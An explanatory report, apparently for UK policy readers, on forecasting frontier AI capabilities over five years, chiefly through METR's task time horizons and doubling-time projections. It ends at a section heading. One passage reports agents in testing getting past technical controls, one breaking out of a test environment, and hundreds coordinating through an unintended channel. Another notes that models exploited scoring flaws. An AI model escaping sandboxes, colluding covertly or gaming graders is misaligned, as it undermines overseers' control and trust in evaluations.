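# Forecasting AI capabilities over the next five years as a basis for planning safety measures

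## The UK government's question and the terms needed to answer it

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do at a future date, and how likely each outcome is. Companies do it to plan products and investment. Governments do it because many measures against dangerous AI take years to build, so ministers must choose them before anyone knows what AI will be able to do when the measures are ready. Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A system that counted as frontier AI in 2023 no longer does, because newer systems are more capable.

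The five years from December 2026 run to the end of 2031. UK officials have mostly looked ahead only to 2030, the date of both of the government's sets of scenarios, so 2031 has had less official attention than the earlier years.

### How the government put the question

In February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the ministry responsible for AI, published a list of topics on which it wanted evidence from researchers. Under a heading on how to assess and prepare for the risks of AI, DSIT (2024) asked what scenarios were possible for various AI risks "1, 3, 5, 10 and more years from now", and which data sources or indicators officials should watch for signs of "major changes in the risk assessment". It also asked which risks were most urgent and how to keep testing the UK's existing crisis plans. DSIT needed the evidence to make decisions, and wanted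 most of it for results due within two to five years.

Between April and September 2023, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, consulted more than 50 experts on how frontier AI would develop. Its paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, became an annex to *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for that year's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Officials wrote that frontier models were "almost certain" to become more capable over the next few years, provided that developers kept their access to data, computing power, money and skills. They added that nobody could tell which capabilities would come, or when.

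Officials were cautious about forecasting AI capabilities for several reasons. Developers know more about their next generation of models than outsiders do. Experts disagreed about how to measure progress. Larger models also seemed to acquire skills that smaller ones lacked and that nobody had designed into them, though some researchers disputed this interpretation. Officials described numerical forecasting as "a limited tool" that often overestimates or underestimates technological progress and can miss the effects of law, culture and public acceptance. They offered five scenarios for 2030 to use alongside it.

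The annex's account of what the models of 2023 lacked has held up well. It listed better memory, planning, accuracy and autonomy as the abilities future systems would need, and developers have since made large advances, especially in autonomy. But it gave no dates, so a minister could not have learned from it whether to expect capable autonomous agents in 2025 or in 2035.

The government also founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to improve its own understanding of AI, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (AISI in both cases). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave it the job of testing new types of AI and researching ways to protect the public from a technology whose progress the paper called "fast and unpredictable". DSIT's list of questions followed three months later.

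DSIT no longer exists. In July 2026 the Prime Minister divided its functions among other departments, and AI strategy and AISI both moved to the Cabinet Office, alongside a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The Cabinet Office now has to answer the question, which has become more pressing. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question him on policy, that humans "must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). To act on that principle, officials need some idea of what the systems will be able to do, and by when.

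### Why ministers cannot wait for the answer

A safety measure's lead time is the time between deciding on it and having it work. To get AISI working, for example, the government had to recruit specialists whom AI companies also wanted, build new tests, and arrange access to private firms' models. AISI published its first public overview of what frontier systems can do on 18 December 2025, after two years of testing, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). That was 25 months after it was founded. AISI was of some use sooner because it also passes findings directly to officials and developers, according to its *Our Research Agenda*. Still, if the government had waited until 2025 to be sure it needed such a body, it would not have had a mature one in 2026.

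Laws have the same problem, because somebody has to enforce them. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until the state created an inspectorate in 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

Waiting does have advantages, because evidence improves with time and money spent on the wrong danger is lost. The wisdom of waiting depends on whether the government can expect enough warning to put a measure in place, and GO-Science noted in 2023 that risky capabilities might develop faster than the measures meant to contain them. Ministers are already committing money despite this uncertainty. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect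 biological threats, although nobody knows what AI will be able to do in biology by the time the lab is fully operational.

### Capability, deployment and social effect

AI may be able to do a job many years before people use it to do that job. A capability is what a system can do when tested. Deployment is how widely people use the system, and for what. Social effect is what changes as a result, such as employment or the number of successful cyberattacks.

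In cyber defence, capability, deployment and social effect arrive at different times. Frontier models can already find weaknesses in software. Deployment in British government was at an early stage in October 2026, when two pilots had helped officials find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities and ministers decided to extend the work, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The social effect that ministers want, public services that are harder to attack, will come later still, and it also depends on things that no test of a model can measure, such as how fast departments fix what the models find and how fast attackers improve.

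For *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), analysts at the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) moved job losses out of the adoption category and into their own, so as not to confuse how widely people use AI with its effect on employment. Their figures show how differently use and capability can grow. ChatGPT's weekly users rose fourfold, from roughly 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million by late 2025. Over a somewhat longer period, from March 2024 to February 2026, the length of software task that frontier models could complete about half the time rose 180-fold, from approximately 4 minutes to 12 hours. The two ratios measure different things and should not be ranked against each other, but a planner who used the growth in task length to predict the growth in users would greatly overestimate it.

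Vague targets cause a similar confusion. Many forecasts concern "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most mental work. The experts GO-Science consulted in 2023 gave dates for the first AGI ranging from 2025 to 2070, and some said it would never arrive. They disagreed partly about the technology and partly about what the term means, and the dates alone don't show how much each contributed to the spread. GO-Science therefore framed its paper around particular capabilities. This is better for safety planning because a model that can break into a hospital's computers is dangerous even if it can't do most other mental work.

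### Extrapolation, forecast and scenario

Once the capability is specific, there are still different ways to make a statement about its future. Take the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, put this at 12 hours in February 2026. Here are an extrapolation, a forecast and a scenario about it, in that order, with a growth rate, a probability and a story invented for the purpose:

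- If the length doubles every six months from its value in February 2026, it will reach 192 hours in February 2028.
- There is a 60% chance that, by the end of February 2028, some AI system will complete 192-hour software tasks half the time.
- It is 2028. AI systems carry out software projects that once took a person five weeks, large firms have handed them routine maintenance, and a fault in one popular system has just stopped payments at several banks.

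An extrapolation extends a measured trend on the assumption that it will continue, without estimating how likely that is. A forecast includes a probability, so it has to allow for the chance that the trend will speed up or break. Anyone can score a forecast afterwards, but one result proves little because an event with a 60% chance fails to happen four times in ten. A long record shows whether a forecaster's probabilities are reliable.

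A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, with no probability attached. GO-Science describes its 2026 set as "not predictions" and does not assess how likely each one is. A scenario is useful if it exposes a weakness in a plan. In the example above, an official might discover that no regulator has the power to order a bank to switch off the faulty system, which is worth knowing even if the payments never stop.

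DSIT asked for scenarios, but it also asked which risks are most urgent. Scenarios alone cannot answer that, because urgency depends partly on likelihood. GO-Science defends scenarios on the ground that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". That seems right for 2036 but is too strong for 2027, because recent measurements considerably narrow the range of plausible outcomes for that year. It is harder to judge how far into the five-year period they will continue to do so.

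### Doubling times

Many of the quantities in this subject have grown exponentially for a time, which means that they multiply by the same factor in each equal period. The usual way to state the pace is the doubling time, the time in which the quantity becomes twice as large. If H0 is the value today and d is the doubling time, the value after a time t is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

with t and d in the same unit. In May 2026 AISI published tests in which the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The most recent models were well above that trend, according to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, his September statement to Parliament. Suppose a model can complete one-hour tasks today. With a doubling time of five months, the figure after a year is 2^(12/5), or about 5.3 hours. After five years it is 2^(60/5),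 which is 4,096 hours, about two years of full-time work for one person.

Over five years, the result depends heavily on d. With a doubling time of seven months instead of five, the same model would reach about 380 hours, or between nine and ten working weeks. A two-month disagreement about d therefore changes the five-year result by a factor of more than ten, though it hardly matters over one year.

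The formula can also convert a lead time into growth in the length of tasks that models can handle. AISI took 25 months to publish its first public overview. If task length doubled every five months, it would double five times in that period, and models could handle tasks 32 times as long at the end as at the start. A similar institution founded in December 2026 and built at the same speed would publish its first overview in January 2029. If the trend held, its founders would have to design it for systems that could handle tasks 32 times as long as today's.

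Rearranging the formula gives the doubling time from two measurements. METR's figures rose 180-fold in 23 months. Since 180 is about 2 to the power 7.5, they doubled seven and a half times, or roughly once every three months. Two endpoints give only an average, though, and an unusually high or low result at either end would shift it. METR's software tasks also differ from AISI's cyber tasks, so doubling times of three months for one and five for the other don't contradict each other.

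Growth in computing power is also different from growth in capability. Kendall wrote in *24 Months*, when she was Technology Secretary, that the computing power that developers use to train frontier models has grown four to five times a year for over a decade. That is a doubling every five to six months, close to AISI's figure for cyber tasks. But the similar rates don't guarantee that doubling this input will keep doubling the length of tasks that models can complete.

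### What frontier AI can do in December 2026

Forecasts now start from a high level of capability. The strongest systems work as agents: a person sets a goal, and the system plans the steps, uses software tools and carries on for hours or days with little or no supervision. METR found in February that the best systems could complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than a working day, and developers have released stronger models since. By comparison, GO-Science's example of an autonomous agent in 2023 was AutoGPT, a program that frequently got stuck in a loop. Today's systems find security flaws well enough that the Treasury committed £70 million in October to a centre that will use AI tools to search for them across the UK's critical infrastructure and economy. Attackers can use the same skill. Over the summer, agents under test or in development got past technical controls,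 and one exploited a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through an unintended channel. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all reported incidents of this general kind. Narayan told Parliament that all of them arose in testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately lowered, and that existing good security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them.

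## Measuring progress by the length of tasks AI can complete

Most projections of AI over the next five years start from the length of the tasks that a system can complete. METR calls this length the system's time horizon, and its chart of time horizons against release dates has become the standard evidence that AI is improving exponentially. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's task set "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems. METR's results are given in hours of skilled human work, which are easier to picture than the percentage scores most benchmarks produce, especially for an official who has never seen the questions.

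### From 228 tasks to one number

METR's current set, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest take between 20 and 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail. A task might be to write a particular function or to train a program that sorts data into categories. METR groups the tasks into 79 families and gives each member of a large family less weight, so that one kind of problem doesn't dominate.

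METR measures how long a task takes people by paying skilled professionals to attempt it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR typically collects around four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. If two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would be two and a half hours.

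There are often too few valid successes to do this, so METR uses an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks (Nguyen and Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). Estimates are far more common among the long tasks, which matter most for today's systems. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more had a measured human time.

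METR then gives the AI system a set of software tools and runs it on each task, usually six to eight times, because the same system can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Staff look for runs in which the system exploited flaws in the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct those scores. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

The last step turns thousands of passes and failures into one curve per system:

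log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·log2(t)

Here t is the human time for a task, in minutes, and p is the probability that the system passes it. The left side is the log-odds of success (using the natural logarithm), which is zero when p is 0.5 and positive when success is more likely than failure. α reflects how capable the system is overall, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. METR chooses the α and β that make the observed results most probable. Rearranging the formula gives the task length for any chosen probability:

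t = 2^((α − log(p/(1−p)))/β)

At p = 0.5 the log-odds are zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 0.8 they are log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.386, so the 80% time horizon is 2^((α − 1.386)/β).

### A worked curve

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's March 2026 note on modelling choices, by Alexander Barry, put its 50% time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and the figures in the note imply an 80% time horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Those two points fix the whole curve. From 70 minutes to 720 minutes is 3.36 doublings, over which the log-odds fall from 1.386 to zero, so β is 1.386/3.36, or 0.412. Since log2(720) is 9.49, α is 0.412 × 9.49, or 3.91. The curve then gives a probability for a task of any length:

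| Human time for the task | log2(t) | Log-odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 | 3.91 | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 3.91 | 2.30 | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 6.13 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 7.91 | 0.65 | 66% |
| 12 hours | 9.49 | 0 | 50% |
| 30 hours | 10.81 | −0.55 | 37% |

The curve is shallow, with each doubling of task length cutting the odds of success by only about a third. This is why the 80% time horizon is ten times shorter than the 50% one. In METR's original 2025 paper, the gap was about fivefold. Planners who want to know what AI can do dependably therefore need a much shorter time horizon than the headline 50% figure. The formula gives a 99% time horizon of 19 seconds for Opus 4.6, but that figure is unreliable because it depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on a few odd failures at trivial tasks. METR does not report a 99% time horizon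 because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

Near a system's 50% time horizon, results cluster by task, so trying again helps with some tasks and is useless for many others. METR reports that on tasks near the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, the system passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs at the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. This clustering lowers an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts at a 12-hour task, which would be 97% if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

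### The measured trend

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, found that the 50% time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. In January 2026, METR re-measured 14 models on its enlarged task set. Using its old results for the earliest models, it found a similar doubling time since 2019, at 196 days, or a little over six months. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days, or about three months, for those released since 2024.

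| Model and release date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3, April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
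| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The exact pace since 2024 is uncertain, partly because it depends on which tasks are used. When METR replaced its old set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. But the acceleration also appears in the old set, where the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, so the new tasks didn't cause it.

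METR also corrected an error in March 2026. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. The figures in the table up to Opus 4.5, and the 89-day doubling time, predate this correction. The effect on the trend is probably small, because time horizons doubled about six times between early 2024 and the end of 2025, and cutting the latest ones by 20% removes only a third of one doubling. That would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 94.

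### Running out of hard tasks

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The benchmark had become saturated, meaning that systems scored too high for it to measure differences between them.

METR needs plenty of tasks that a system fails in order to estimate its time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time. By early 2026 it had few left. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks rated above eight hours. As *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out, successes like these rule out a short time horizon, but without failures on the longest tasks almost nothing rules out a very long one. The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon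 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is more than three and a half doublings. At the recent pace that is nearly 11 months of progress, so the measurement could not show whether the model was ahead of the trend or behind it.

*How to game the METR plot*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer shash42, pointed out that comparisons between leading models in 2025 already depended on only 14 tasks, those between one and four hours long. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could, even by accident, raise its model's score by training on similar material.

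In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR wrote that it must build much longer tasks. Cotra thought her colleagues might struggle to do this quickly enough, and wondered whether the idea of a time horizon stops making sense for projects that take several weeks. Teams usually divide such projects among their members, which is hard to do with an hour of debugging. METR counts only work that can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Long tasks that meet this condition are probably rare in ordinary work as well as hard to write.

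On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR has added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The length of tasks AI can complete is still growing exponentially where a program can check the answer.

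Models did less well at tasks that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Two grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the post, expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish. This makes automated AI research particularly hard to forecast, because choosing what to investigate is a large part of research.

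### What a time horizon leaves out

A 12-hour time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can complete, not how long the system takes to complete them or how long it can run unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

METR's testers start each task with as little context as a new employee or freelance contractor would have, while most professionals work on projects they already know. A programmer who has maintained the same system for years might need 20 minutes for a repair that takes one of METR's testers two hours. METR therefore thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long experts take in their own jobs, and advises against reading an eight-hour time horizon as a day of an experienced employee's work.

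METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. The instructions are complete, nobody else is involved, and a program can check the result. The 2025 paper found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks. In later work, they scored substantially lower when METR judged the results as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. People disagree about what these gaps mean.

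The tidiness of the test tasks is less of a problem for some of the dangers governments worry about. An attempt to break into a computer either works or doesn't, and the attacker finds out quickly. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results that a program can check. A time horizon is therefore probably a better guide to some kinds of hacking than to the work of a hospital manager. The AI Security Institute's own tests measure task lengths in cyber security, so they bear more directly on that danger.

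METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons for other kinds of work, but from very different starting points, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In some fields the method barely works. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time a video-understanding task takes a person poorly predicted whether an AI would pass it, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of office and other work. Task length is the wrong measure of AI progress if a task that takes a person four hours is no harder for an AI than one that takes ten minutes.

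### How the estimates stand up to testing

The statistical criticism also applies to software tasks, where the method works best. In his March 2026 note for METR, Barry examined how much the time horizons would change if he had made other reasonable choices in the analysis. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive, because it was closest to the upper end of the task set.

Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon depended partly on its results on very easy tasks. Systems occasionally fail these for no obvious reason, which makes the fitted curve shallower and raises the success rate it predicts on long tasks. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved its results, its estimated 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% time horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Fitting several alternative curves lowered recent models' 50%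 time horizons by up to 35%.

A few tasks also had a large effect on the estimates. About 15% of the set is public, and when Barry removed those tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine learning optimisation problems, on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspected that the drop reflected how much a few tasks can affect the result.

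Barry was least sure about errors in the human times. He estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. With errors this large, the tasks that appear longest tend to be ones whose length was overestimated. To see how much this inflated the results, Barry added more noise to the data, measured how far the time horizons rose, and worked backwards to estimate what they would have been without any noise. This gave 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, a 36% reduction, although he warned that the method was very uncertain. Most of the alternatives he tried gave results within METR's published intervals, and he thought the choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of statistics.

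Errors of this size matter less for a trend than for a single measurement. If every human completion time is too long by the same factor, so is every time horizon, but the doubling time doesn't change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), supports this. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's averages ignore, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

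If the doubling time is 89 days, a constant 40% error in measured time horizons would shift the date AI reaches a given horizon by about two months. Only an error that grows with task length would change the estimated growth rate. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which can't be tested with the available data. If it did, the longest tasks look shorter than they are, and true growth is faster than the chart shows.

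METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption by replacing log2(t), where t is the human time, with a flexible curve fitted to the data and shared by all 26 systems. Difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. A tenfold increase in task length from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty for an AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their models also predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting better than METR's approach did, on all 12 scores they calculated.

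This undermines the assumption that equal multiples of the time horizon are equal gains. It matters most for GPT-4-generation systems, whose time horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. In that period, an increase from 4 to 15 minutes barely changed a system's chance of passing tasks of any given length.

Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth METR found, and they found human time a good predictor of difficulty across the software tasks as a whole. For the strongest systems, their curves nearly coincide with METR's. They also calculated an ability score for each system without using human time, and after rescaling, these scores matched METR's published time horizons almost exactly. METR's line therefore seems to track a real and steadily rising ability at software, but its conversion of that ability into minutes is inaccurate between 2 and 30 minutes. The conversion could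 also be inaccurate above 30 hours, where METR's old set had no tasks. If difficulty again rose little with task length there, time horizons would rise rapidly without much gain in ability. If difficulty rose steeply, progress would appear to stall.

### Two alternatives

BRIDGE, a method published in February 2026, avoids the cost of timing people on every task. It reverses METR's approach by estimating how long a task would take a person from how well AI models perform on it. The method uses models' passes and failures to estimate how hard each task is for AI, then uses tasks with known human times to convert that difficulty into hours. Researchers can then estimate the length of tasks that nobody has timed, including whole benchmarks designed for other purposes.

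However, the conversion is only as accurate as the link between difficulty and time. In the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for an AI, so the models' results can't be used to tell them apart. For tasks longer than any that people have been timed completing, the method has to assume that the link still holds. BRIDGE can estimate times for many tasks from a limited number of human timings, but people still need to be timed on long tasks.

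The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, measures progress without using human time. It is based on item-response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers, which estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together. If one model has taken both an easy benchmark and a hard one, its results link the two, so a weak model that took only the easy benchmark can be placed on the same scale as a strong model that took only the hard one. The index can therefore combine many benchmarks and keep measuring progress after one of them saturates, which METR's set could not do. However, its points have no natural unit. A rise of ten points shows that a model has improved, but an official can't tell from it whether the model can now do a week's work or defeat a hospital's security.

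METR used the index in November 2026 to assess how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This comparison is valid only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point lower down. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI satisfies this condition. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that a benchmark point or a doubling of task length is equally consistent. The index is therefore stronger evidence about which models are ahead than about exactly how much progress has accelerated.

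Some forecasters convert the index back into hours, which combines the weaknesses of both measures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such conversions with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their models handle real work inside the companies. For the best models available on 1 September 2026, the conversion gave an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate from Google's (about 9 minutes). The direction of the gap fits METR's own warnings about messy work. Its size is much less certain, because METR trusted its direct measurements only up to 16 hours and because, as Naam's critics have objected, some of the tasks that employees give an AI may be impossible for anyone.

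## How far a capability trend can be projected

Projecting a time horizon takes one multiplication. The difficulty is in choosing the doubling time, because METR's data support several.

### One starting point and three doubling times

Suppose the best AI systems have a 50% time horizon of 16 hours in December 2026. Sixteen hours is the longest horizon METR could measure reliably on its old tasks, and it is probably too low for today's systems. A doubling time of 3.5 months is close to the pace METR has measured since 2024. Seven months was its original estimate for 2019 to 2025, and twelve months would be slower than any multi-year pace in its data.

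At the fastest of these rates, a doubling every 3.5 months, the time horizon would double 17.1 times in five years. It would grow about 145,000-fold, from 16 hours to 2.3 million, or roughly 1,150 working years of about 2,000 hours each. With a seven-month doubling time, it would double 8.6 times and grow 380-fold, to three working years. With a twelve-month doubling time, it would double five times and reach 512 hours, or about three working months of 167 hours each.

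| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 172 hours | 1,855 hours | 2.3 million hours (1,150 working years) |
| 7 months | 53 hours | 172 hours | 6,090 hours (3 working years) |
| 12 months | 32 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours (3 working months) |
| Longest divided by shortest | 5.4 | 29 | about 4,500 |

If two projections start from the same level but assume different doubling times, d1 and d2, the ratio between them grows exponentially. After time t it is 2^(t/d1 − t/d2). For doubling times of 3.5 and 12 months, the ratio is 5.4 after one year and grows by a factor of 5.4 each year after that.

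The starting point matters much less. Citing a report in *The Information*, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Starting from 40 hours instead of 16 would multiply every time horizon in the table by 2.5 and leave the ratios unchanged.

It is hard to say what a task of 1,150 working years would be. It would fill about 29 careers of 40 years, so METR could never time a person doing it. Companies finish software projects of that size by dividing the work, for instance among 230 programmers for five years, but METR's kind of task doesn't allow that. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra doubts that many tasks inherently take even a year. One possible exception she gives is a hard conjecture that a mathematician struggles with for a year before breaking through.

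If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI system that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning the work and others carrying it out. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task. Still, her argument suggests that the time horizon to watch for is between two weeks and a few months of work. A projected time horizon of 1,150 years then means only that the length of a software task is no longer an obstacle.

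Planners can avoid these absurd lengths by asking when AI will reach a chosen time horizon H. Rearranging the doubling formula gives

t = d × log2(H/H0)

where H0 is today's time horizon. Going from 16 hours to a working month takes 3.4 doublings, so AI would get there in December 2027, around the end of 2028 or in spring 2030, depending on the doubling time. These dates are 29 months apart, which is easier to plan around than a 4,500-fold range but still matters. If the government began a measure now and it took 25 months, as AISI's first public overview did, it would be ready in January 2029. That would be 13 months late at the fastest rate and more than a year early at the slowest.

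### What happened to earlier projections

The best-known projection comes from METR's March 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It projected that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month, if the paper's results carried over to real software work. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 55 minutes. Going from there to a month of work takes 7.5 doublings, and at seven months per doubling, AI would get there in the middle of 2029.

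Progress has been much faster than the seven-month trend, which projected a time horizon of just over three hours for March 2026. METR measured 12 hours for a model released that February and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, released in the spring. Measurements this high are imprecise, but even the lower end of METR's interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours, was more than double the projection. On the seven-month trend, AI would not have reached 16 hours until July 2027.

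METR had noticed in 2025 that growth might have sped up the year before, though it had data on only a handful of models. A four-month doubling time would have projected about nine hours for March 2026, a much smaller error. If AI can complete tasks that take a working week in November 2026, month-long tasks are only two doublings away. AI would reach them in mid-2027 at 3.5 months per doubling and by the end of 2028 even at twelve, ahead of the original projection in both cases. It may not be able to complete tasks of that length in ordinary software work.

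METR's figures from January 2026 allow a fairer test, because they include doubling times for three different periods. METR calculated all three from models released by November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5.3 hours. Projecting each one forward by a year gives:

| Models used | Doubling time | Projection for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
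| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

The result was about 40 hours, if the estimate of a working week for GPT-6 Astra is right. Projecting from the longest period gave less than half that figure, and projecting from the shortest gave more than twice as much. The projection from models since 2023 was very close, though partly by luck, since "about a week" is a rounded figure and METR had changed its tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) provides some independent support for the trend since 2023. It recalculated the doubling time over that period with data available in October and got 129 days, so the models released in 2026 had hardly changed the doubling time.

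Projections of even faster growth have done worse. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, included a forecast curve on which time horizons grow faster than exponentially. That August, forum users replying to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared the curve with the latest results. It put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while OpenAI's new GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached only about 1 hour 10 minutes.

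*AI 2027* projected that the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, would rise from about 64% to 85% by the end of August 2025. It rose to about 75%, roughly half the expected gain. But Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, so models passed the projected score less than eight months late. An extrapolation can be badly wrong about the score on a given date and still help someone who needs to know in which year models will reach it.

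All these tests concern benchmarks rather than real work. Naam found that *AI 2027*'s projected 80% time horizons were more than 110 times those he derived from OpenAI's and Google's internal data. The horizon derived from OpenAI's data also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied. Four months is a short period, but the slower growth is a reason not to assume that the gap between real work and the benchmark trend stays constant.

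### How the choice of period changes the trend

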